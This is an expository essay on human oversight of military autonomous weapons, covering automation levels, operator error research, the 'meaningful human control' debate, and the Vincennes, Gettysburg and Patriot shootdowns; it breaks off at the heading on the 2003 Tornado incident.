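# Human oversight of military autonomous systems: human error, safety and the ethics of human presence

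## How the operator's job changes as weapons do more on their own

Human oversight of military autonomous systems is the work of directing, approving, watching or limiting weapons and targeting software that carry out parts of an attack by themselves. The people who do it include a sailor at the console of a ship's air-defence system, a pilot in charge of several drones, an analyst who reviews targets proposed by a program, and a commander who decides where and for how long a weapon may search on its own. Armed forces began to automate crews' work in the 1950s, when jet bombers and missiles left too little time to do everything by hand, and psychologists and engineers have long studied the effects on operators. The public argument over whether a person must take part in every attack is more recent, dating mostly from 2012 and 2013, when campaign groups began to press governments for a ban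 on weapons that select their own targets.

Air defence shows the change most plainly, because the task has stayed much the same while crews do less of it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army Research Laboratory, starts with gun crews, who found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. When long-range bombers arrived, crews had to hit aircraft far away, with missiles too expensive to fire in a barrage. Somebody had to choose which battery would fire one missile, or at most two, at which target, and keep friendly fighters out of the way. A US command system called Missile Minder came to recommend which battery should engage which target, and its operators could let it generate the orders for an air battle. Patriot, the missile system that the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, put some of that decision logic into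 the weapon itself.

### One engagement, four ways

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a battery's radar picks up an object 100 kilometres away and the battery must launch before the object comes within 40 kilometres. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers the 60 kilometres between those points in four minutes, and a ballistic missile at 1,500 metres a second covers them in 40 seconds. In that time, a person or a machine has to detect the object, identify it, decide whether to attack, fire, and then abort if the decision proves wrong.

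| Step | Manual control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human off the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator, on the radar picture | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Identify | Operator | Computer proposes, operator checks | Computer; operator may check | Computer |
| Decide | Operator | Operator approves or refuses | Computer, unless the operator vetoes | Computer, within limits people set earlier |
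| Fire | Operator | Computer, after approval | Computer, if no veto comes | Computer |
| Abort | Operator, if the missile accepts a recall | Operator, likewise | Operator, likewise | Nobody at that moment |
| Time the person has | The whole 4 minutes, or 40 seconds | What remains once the computer has proposed | The veto period | None during the attack |

Under manual control, the operator spends the four minutes studying the track, so when she decides, she remembers where it came from and whether it turned when warned. She can't do this against the ballistic missile, because 40 seconds is barely enough time to identify it. Manual work can also lead to errors even when there is more time. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan list overload, biased judgement and inconsistent results among the problems of automating too little.

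With a human in the loop, the system cannot use force unless a person authorises it. The operator now starts with the computer's answer on the screen and has to decide whether to believe it. If the computer takes ten seconds to answer, she has nearly four minutes to check the answer when the aircraft is approaching and half a minute when the missile is.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If she does nothing, the system fires. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve the launch, and an automatic mode, in which an operator may veto it. Cummings and colleagues describe these as management by consent and management by exception. In automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch, which they judge too short to work out whether a track is false or friendly. The crew's equipment and the view on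 the screen may be identical in the two modes, but in automatic mode an operator who is still unsure at second 14 has in effect consented to the launch.

A human off the loop has finished work before the target appears. The system selects and attacks targets with nobody watching or able to step in. Somebody chose the area, the hours and the kind of target, perhaps with days to think about it, but that person was judging a class of future situations and never saw this one. Many writers call the same arrangement "out of the loop", including Human Rights Watch, whose *Losing Humanity* (2012) made the three positions familiar outside engineering. Five months later, Human Rights Watch (2013) added that some weapons technically have a person on the loop, but the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of it. Identifying those weapons requires knowing what the supervisor could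 see and how many seconds she had to step in, which an organisation chart does not show.

The loop positions are also less detailed than the range of automation they describe. The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided automation into ten levels, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2, 3 and 4 it offers a set of actions, a short list and a single suggestion, respectively. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves (human in the loop), and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto (human on the loop). From level 7 upwards the operator learns of the action only afterwards, if at all, and at level 10 the computer ignores the operator. A crew can move between levels during a battle. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic to meet a ballistic missile hands part of her job to the computer and can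 take it back later. The loop position therefore describes a system's setting at a given minute and may reveal little about the hardware.

### Weapons that attack and software that proposes

Levels 2 to 4 cover most of what soldiers mean by a decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. A targeting program that lists buildings, for example, cannot hurt anyone until a person accepts an entry and orders a strike on it with a separate weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action.

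A system with several modes is harder to classify. Diplomats negotiating in Geneva have leaned towards judging a system by what it can do. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons, describes a combination of components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". In September 2026 the group's chair told delegates, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the deciding factor is a system's capabilities, not its designed purpose and primary function. On that reading, a battery with an automatic mode would seem to count as an autonomous weapon even on a day when its crew approves every shot.

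Decision-support software falls outside such a definition, however little its users check. That is defensible, because a person who must approve a strike can refuse it, and a strike proposed for tomorrow leaves hours to call someone who knows the area. But that time helps only if someone uses it to check. An analyst with a hundred proposals and a deadline may give each one less attention than an air-defence operator gives a single track, and a software fault can then recur throughout the list. The two kinds of system share a weakness in the human role, and research on that weakness began in factories and cockpits.

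### Why watching is hard

Sheridan calls the operator's new job supervisory control, in which a person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when needed, and learns from what happened. The idea came from spaceflight. A controller on Earth cannot steer a distant craft by hand when each signal takes minutes or hours to arrive, so Sheridan proposed dividing the intelligence between the people on the ground and a computer on board. In an air-defence engagement, most of the planning and instructing happens before the object appears, so in the seconds afterwards the operator mainly monitors and intervenes.

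People are poor at monitoring. Studies going back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth's, published in 1950, found that someone watching for rare signals notices fewer of them as time passes, which is known as the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display where very little happens for only about half an hour. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an alarm must do it. That phrase is too strong for a gradual decline, but her next question, who notices when the alarm has stopped working, is harder to get around. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she observed that people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

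To intervene well, an operator needs situation awareness as well as attention. The psychologist Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three layers: perceiving what is happening, comprehending what it means and projecting what comes next. An operator may perceive that a track is descending without comprehending that it is on an approach to an airfield, and so fail to expect it to slow down and land. Someone who controls a process by hand builds this awareness as she works, whereas a monitor has to assemble it on demand. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor with a 15-second veto has far less time. The comparison is partly unfair, because an air picture is simpler than a chemical works and the supervisor has already been sitting in front of it, though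 only watching.

Operators also lose skills they don't use, which is the basis of the best-known argument by Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks tend to be difficult and come up rarely, so the operator gets little practice at them. When she does have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. She then needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but she is out of practice and has more to do. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator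 training, because they so rarely require a person to step in.

An organisation installs a computer because it decides faster than people do and takes more into account, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. The operator cannot redo the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough for the original task, it is unclear why it should be good enough for this check. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She recommended that the computer use methods and work at a speed that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient, though few designers of missile defences could accept the loss of speed.

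Bainbridge wrote about process industries, with examples from the flight deck, and reasoned from other people's studies, so her conclusions may not all carry over to weapons. A chemical plant usually has a safe state, and she would have it shut down automatically where doing so costs little. An air-defence crew has no equivalent safe state, because holding fire protects an airliner but leaves a city undefended if the target is a warhead. She did consider failures that unfold within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors. For these she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost, and if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Applied to weapons, that is a more radical position than most militaries hold. Hawley and colleagues, who wrote for soldiers about the Patriot system, thought the move to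 supervision was unavoidable because threats had become too fast and too numerous. They still reached a conclusion close to Bainbridge's, that supervision works when a skilled operator stays in fairly continuous and meaningful contact with the system, and that automation tends to take that contact away.

### Following the machine

An operator who cannot keep track of events herself will rely on the computer's account of them. Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, without enough checking. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, whose work Hawley and colleagues cite, found that relying on automated decisions can make people less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions.

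Psychologists distinguish two errors that people make when relying on automation. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong prompt. For example, an operator approves a launch against an airliner that the display labels as hostile, even though its height and speed fit an airliner. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it, as when a real attacker crosses the screen with a harmless label and nobody checks it. How easily each error happens depends on whether the operator must approve an attack or can only veto it. An error of commission requires her to press something when the system needs approval, but when she has only a veto, she can make much the same error by doing nothing, and the distinction between acting wrongly and failing to act starts to blur.

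An operator who agrees with a machine that turns out to be wrong is not necessarily biased. If a label is right 99 times in 100, and she has no other source and only 15 seconds, accepting it may be the best she can do. Showing bias requires evidence that she had contrary information within reach and time to use it. Otherwise the fault lies with whoever set up the job. Operators who have seen too many false alarms can also stop believing the true ones, and training that only encourages suspicion will make this more common. Hawley and colleagues recommend trust that matches the system's real reliability, which means that crews need to learn in which situations it goes wrong. Psychologists have also found that how often people correct a faulty machine varies a good deal with the task.

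### Slips, mistakes and accidents waiting in the system

Accident investigators need more precise terms than "human error", and most of them borrow these from the British psychologist James Reason. In *Human Error* (1990), Reason separated slips from mistakes. A slip is an error in carrying out a good plan, as when an operator means to refuse track 14 but clicks on track 41. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong, as when she takes a descending airliner for an attacker and then correctly follows the procedure for attackers. Better buttons prevent slips but not mistakes, which come from wrong beliefs. A box asking "Are you sure?" will not help an operator who is already certain that the airliner is attacking.

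Reason saw both as partly the product of conditions the organisation had created earlier, which he came to call latent conditions. The organisation may have issued a manual that overstated the system's accuracy, bought a display that hides altitude in a second window, or cut the exercise in which crews would have met a false track. Such decisions can do no harm for years, until an operator's error combines with several of them. Reason's account doesn't excuse the operator, but it treats her as the last of several people who contributed to the accident, so an investigator who has identified her error still has to look for the earlier ones.

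Automation changes the kinds of error that occur. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose work James Reason built on, sorted human performance into practised skill, the application of known rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. Hawley and colleagues apply this scheme to air defence, where computers take over most of the skilled routine and many of the rules, and the operator keeps the unfamiliar cases. Operators therefore make fewer slips of the hand. More of the remaining errors are mistakes of understanding or errors by the people who set up the system, and a wrong setting can misdirect every later engagement.

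The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, argues that some systems will produce disasters however careful their staff are. These systems are interactively complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too fast for anyone to stop and think. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, not because they are frequent. Adding a safety device may therefore add one more part that interacts with the rest.

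An air-defence network fits Perrow's description rather well. Several radars, identification equipment and neighbouring batteries feed one picture, and a wrong label can lead to a launch within seconds. Perrow's critics include a group of researchers at Berkeley, who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control and found organisations that ran dangerous, complex operations for years with few serious accidents. They credited this to constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior staff to call a halt. Other critics complain that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easy to find both after a disaster. His idea of tight coupling is still useful here, because a person who must approve a launch gives a tightly coupled system some slack. If she has too little time, she still has the formal role but no longer provides that slack.

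### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Engineers had known most of this for decades when the phrase "meaningful human control" entered politics. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in response to its own government. In 2013 ministers told Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and said this would be legal if the system could properly assess the rules of war. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) pointed out that a promise of human control means very little unless it says more about that control. Nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters, so every weapon is under human control in some sense. The word "meaningful" was needed to distinguish adequate control from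 this minimal kind.

Article 36 argued that meaningful human control has three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects of the attack; a person must start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because in the group's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each needed their own timely consideration. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control had to amount to more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The group did not define the threshold, and in its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons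 (CCW)* (2013) it asked diplomats at what point human control ceases to be meaningful.

They have not answered it, partly because people use the phrase about different things. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers had dropped the words "over individual attacks". Some then meant control over the weapon as a whole, while others meant control over its critical functions. A commander who sets a weapon's area and hours of operation has control under one reading but not another.

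Writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco objects to all three ingredients. She argues that the law of war already requires attackers to inform themselves, that requiring a positive action for each attack sacrifices the speed for which armies want autonomy, and that accountability comes after the event and does not alter what the weapon does. She would look for control across the weapon's whole life, in the choices of designers and campaign planners as well as operators. Her objection about speed is the strongest, though it leaves open whether the requirement is worth the lost speed. Her objection about accountability is less convincing, since people who expect to answer for a decision often make it more carefully. Her wider view does cover the decisions that Reason called latent conditions. But when control is spread over so many people, there may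 be no one who considered the particular target on the day of the attack, and Article 36 set out to ensure that someone did.

Governments have their own reasons for keeping the term loose. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses "appropriate" human judgement instead, and in September 2025 delegates in Geneva were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). A year later the experts agreed by consensus on a text that requires control and human judgement, but states still disagreed about what those words meant. The United Nations transcript records Turkey's position that this wording does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review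 Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, while Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control and warned against a myriad of national interpretations. According to press and ministry reports gathered in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), the conference, held in November 2026, gave diplomats a mandate to begin drafting an instrument, but no specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, which nearly 100 countries had supported and the United States, among others, opposed.

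## Two Aegis cruisers that shot down the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

US Navy cruisers have twice shot down aircraft that posed no threat to them. USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board, and USS Gettysburg shot down one of the Navy's own fighters over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, screens and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Both had a human in the loop, and each captain made the decision to fire.

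### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry into the first case. Its report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), is usually called the Fogarty report. He had evidence that accident investigators seldom get, because Aegis records what its sensors detect and most of what its operators do at their consoles. Technicians could compare the ship's tapes with the crew's testimony second by second, but they could not recover what the captain and his closest advisers had called up on their own displays.

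In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were attacking shipping in the Persian Gulf, and American warships were escorting tankers through it. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate Stark by mistake in 1987, commanders told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Late in June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence officers warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. American ships had orders to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the US cruiser Vincennes, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the cruiser opened fire on the boats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes later.

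| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, climbing | The crew begins to follow it as track 4131 |
| 06:49–06:50 | Still climbing, and sending a transponder code assigned by the civilian tower | Radio operators begin warnings. Another operator briefly sees a code that Iranian F-14s use, and calls out an F-14 |
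| 06:51 | 28 miles away | The captain tells his superior that he will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns. The superior agrees but wants it warned first |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at it |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | A nearby frigate, USS Sides, gives the last warning. Operators on the Vincennes report that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
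| 06:54:05 | Still climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | Still climbing | Two missiles leave the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The missiles hit |

The airliner was 27 minutes late, but its flight was otherwise ordinary. It stayed inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about three or four miles from the centre line. There is also a fairly ordinary explanation for why it didn't answer the cruiser's warnings. Five of them went out on a military frequency and four on the international distress frequency, and Fogarty found that the wording American ships used did not make clear which aircraft they were calling. Ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian band, and retuning it could take an hour, so the crew could not quickly switch to air traffic control. The fire-control radar that the captain ordered at 06:52 would have alerted a fighter pilot, but an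 airliner normally carries no equipment to detect it.

Two false reports made the airliner look like an attacker. The first was that it was transmitting an F-14's code. Military transponders can reply in a mode called Mode II, which Airbus had never fitted to an airliner. The operator who saw the Mode II reply had set his equipment to query aircraft within a window over Bandar Abbas, and he had to move that window by hand to follow the airliner as it flew on. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command and reviewed the findings, thought it plausible that the operator had picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that morning carried signals unusually far. The code appeared only once, but the airliner remained labelled an F-14.

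The second was the report that the aircraft was descending. The petty officer who coordinated the air picture called out falling altitude on the captain's voice circuit whenever there was a gap, because he feared that officers absorbed in the gunboat fight would forget the aircraft. According to Crist, the petty officer's own console would have shown the altitude rising throughout. Three colleagues backed him up, though perhaps only after they had heard him. The captain's chief adviser on air defence had the same readout in front of him but passed the report on without checking it, and later told the inquiry that he "had no reason to doubt them".

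### Why the crew saw a fighter

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked for a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed. Their analysis introduced into the case the term "scenario fulfilment", in which someone who is already sure what is happening may reject information that does not fit, or misperceive it so that it does. The crew had been told to expect F-14s and were already fighting Iranian forces. Once they believed an F-14 was approaching and ignoring warnings, they would have expected it to dive towards the ship.

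Crist accepted this as the most reasonable explanation, along with fatigue and stress. It is hard to test on a single case because it is a diagnosis made afterwards and could fit almost any error that matches what a crew expected. It also doesn't explain where the falling altitude figures came from. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma, who study data quality, have suggested a possible technical cause. The ships' data link changed the airliner's track number during the flight, and the old number went to a distant military aircraft that really was descending. Anyone who keyed in the old number would have read that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. If this happened, scenario fulfilment may still have played a part, since a crew that expected a descent had less reason to query one, but some of the fault lies in the design of the system rather than in the operator's mind.

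Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave more weight to the shortage of time. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. His ship was turning hard at 30 knots to bring its one working gun to bear, and books were falling from the desks. He wanted to decide before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, because Iran had missiles that could hit his ship from 13 miles away. Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

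Crowe also criticised the displays, although he insisted that Aegis had performed as designed. The large screens that the captain watched showed an aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Crowe wanted the word "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen. When he visited a mock-up, he thought a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

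The two reviewers disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Crowe thought neither false report was decisive. He reasoned that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy that came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship and answered no one, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Both concluded that Rogers had acted properly on what he knew. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identifies Rogers's air-defence adviser as the officer faulted for not verifying information. But the Secretary of Defense ordered the one administrative censure withdrawn, according to his memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight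 655* (1988). Crowe held Iran mainly responsible because it had started the gunboat fight and let an airliner fly into it.

Critics dispute the emphasis on stress and on Iran. The frigate Sides followed the same aircraft, and its crew judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. This is good evidence that a crew could read the data correctly in the time available, though the Sides was 18 miles away and not manoeuvring in a gunfight. The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, wrote the following year that the Vincennes had shown little restraint in the month he had watched it. Fogarty himself recorded that the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight, which complicates Crowe's account of who caused the danger.

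In a 1992 thesis, Kristen Dotterway looked for organisational causes instead of stress, and the Fogarty report contains plenty of them. The ship had sailed at short notice and missed two exercises designed for the Gulf. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, leaving the ship's own air picture to an officer with only on-the-job training. Crist thought this removed a double check. So many stations had joined the command voice circuit that information barely got through. These are what Reason calls latent conditions, and they were all in place before the airliner took off. I would not choose between them and stress, because an equally frightened crew could still have caught the error if it had a working double check.

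### Five minutes in the Red Sea

The Gettysburg reached the Red Sea on 18 December 2024 to run air defence for the warships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking ships there with drones and missiles for more than a year. The Navy published its investigation in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so outsiders cannot compare the ship's recordings with the crew's statements as Fogarty did. The fullest accounts are Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

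The Truman's jets struck targets in Yemen on 21 December. The crew of the cruiser Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the raid, and many on watch did not know when the jets would leave or return. About an hour after the launch, the ship lost Link 16, the network through which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, and did not get it back for three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. When commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. Meanwhile, the watch was changing over, a helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

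In the early hours of 22 December in the Red Sea (11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on the 21st), two Super Hornets were approaching the carrier. Screens on the cruiser Gettysburg showed them as "unknown", and its crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles. The first jet's crew saw the cruiser launch a missile and assumed it was meant for a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it exploded. Within about a minute the cruiser had fired at the second jet, and that missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

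The strike group's lawyer had noticed at 11:25 that one of the supposed missiles was marked as friendly on the display. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

Investigators found that the equipment for telling friend from foe had been unreliable for weeks. Its replies appeared late or failed to match the shared radar picture, and sometimes the secure military mode did not show at all. Nobody had properly reported the faults, so the sailors on watch did not know the equipment was failing that night. They could not tell whether a missing reply meant that an aircraft was not friendly or that the equipment had failed. Navy officials told TWZ that the fault was not limited to cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

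Limited training with the strike group made this harder to catch. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a shortage of supply tankers cut a planned ten-day exercise with the group to two days, and the cruiser was with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also lists a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates who insist when they think a superior is wrong. People who have rarely worked together are less likely to insist.

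Fatigue may also have contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown, but the evidence is weaker. Investigators quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the watch team's understanding of events. They explicitly named fatigue as a cause of a different accident, in which a badly reassembled arresting cable failed on the Truman.

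The investigators were much less hesitant to fault command. They called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent," even though he had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover it. They found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown, and that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he too had failed to assess the risk that had built up. Hodges left his post in January 2025.

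### Two crews, two standards

Advice to trust the computer more would have helped the 1988 crew but harmed the 2024 crew. In 1988, Aegis had the correct altitude and code, but the crew replaced both with what they expected. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the cruiser's own picture was poor in 2024, and investigators criticised the crew for trusting it too much.

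Even so, the Gettysburg's screens showed "unknown", and the crew themselves concluded that the aircraft was a missile, much as the Vincennes's crew had concluded that an unknown aircraft was an F-14. Automation bias therefore explains only part of the 2024 error. The crew relied on the system to identify friendly aircraft, then assumed that an unmarked aircraft was what they expected to see. In Reason's terms, both captains made mistakes rather than slips, since each fired at the track he meant to fire at.

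The official verdicts differ more than the errors do. Crowe judged Rogers by "what was in his mind at the time" and found that he had no other prudent course. The Gettysburg's investigators judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him. Rogers would look much worse by that standard, because a readout a few feet away showed the aircraft climbing, and Hodges would look better by Crowe's, because he believed that cruise missiles were coming. The later standard is more useful for judging oversight, because an operator's sincere belief may excuse the operator but cannot show that the human check worked.

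### Would more automation have helped?

The effect of automation depends on which job it takes over. On the Vincennes, a computer with no power to fire would have addressed the error directly if it had shown "ascending" on the large screen or flagged a spoken report that contradicted the radar. Crowe and Crist disagreed about whether the captain would then have held his fire.

If the computer had decided whether to fire, the outcome would have depended on the rules people had given it. One automatic rule loaded on the Vincennes labelled a track an assumed enemy only if it flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, which no Airbus does. But someone could have programmed in the reasoning that Crowe found sufficient, which was that the aircraft came from a military airfield, was flying at the ship, ignored warnings and was nearly within missile range. All of that was true of Flight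 655. Under that rule, the computer would have shot it down without any misreading, stress or scenario fulfilment, and probably sooner, because Rogers held fire after the aircraft crossed the 20-mile line he had set.

On the Gettysburg, an automatic firing decision would have relied on the same faulty identification equipment. Automation that blocks a shot looks more promising. Kevin Eyer, a retired cruiser captain, wrote before the investigation came out that Aegis challenges a target electronically before firing and will not engage a confirmed friend. He therefore argued, in an essay Station HYPO reprinted as *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, that the shootdown required both human and computer errors. He also believed that a working link between the ships' radars would have removed the danger entirely, which seems too strong given how many other things failed that night. An automatic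 block can prevent a wrong shot without being able to cause one, but it has to identify the aircraft as friendly, so it would not protect an airliner with no military transponder.

A human in the loop did not make either weapon safe. A person's approval adds protection when that person has information the system lacks, or checks the information it has. Rogers relied on an adviser who relied on a petty officer, so several people's agreement amounted to little more than one person's report. Others had independent knowledge but no part in the decision, and none of them could stop the launch in time. They were the crew of the Sides in 1988, and a lawyer at a display and the aircrew watching the missile approach in 2024.

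Human oversight may still prevent mistaken shootdowns, but nobody convenes an investigation when a captain waits and the aircraft turns away. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft, and the day before, the cruiser Halsey had warned off an Iranian F-14. It is impossible to know how many of those encounters would have ended in a missile launch under an automatic rule. Fratricide also still happens. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what US Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*), and friendly fire had brought down three F-15s earlier in the same war.

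## Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. It is harder to say who decided what in these cases than on the two cruisers, where a captain ordered the shot. The officer whose order set off the second launch apparently thought he was only preparing for one.

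The Army classified the reports of its boards of inquiry, so much of what the public knows comes from John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and the lead author of the 2005 primer on air-defence automation. He read the boards' documents, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. He is well informed but not neutral, since he had argued a decade earlier against relying on Patriot's automatic mode.

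### An automatic mode built for nuclear war

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which two soldiers run engagements. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a course at MIT, a tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, while an assistant helps sort out the tracks and fires the missile. At battalion headquarters, a tactical director coordinates several batteries.

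Semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's approval, was a modest advance on Hawk, Patriot's predecessor. Automatic mode leaves the operator only a veto. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls an engineer at one of the main contractors telling him that its logic was adapted from Safeguard, an American defence against ballistic missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. That suited a weapon meant to hit nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly objects to hit by mistake and a single missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace, where a computer has many more chances to misidentify something.

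Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is nearly all or nothing. An operator can stop an engagement but can do little to shape it, because the system has few "decision leverage points", places in the sequence where an operator can influence what the computer does next. Studies that Hawley worked on before the Army fielded the system in 1984 suggested that its logic was too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode.

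The Army came to rely more on Patriot's automatic mode because of ballistic missiles. From 1988 it upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ones, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds because there was too little time to work through an engagement by hand. Experts still disagree about how many Scuds they hit. Bertuccelli quotes the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, who thought they may have intercepted none. The Army nevertheless came out of the war confident in the system, despite anecdotal reports that batteries had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. By 2002 official guidance had made automatic the default mode, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In under two decades, through steps that each made some sense against missiles, the Army had moved its operators from approving shots to vetoing them.

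### The Tornado

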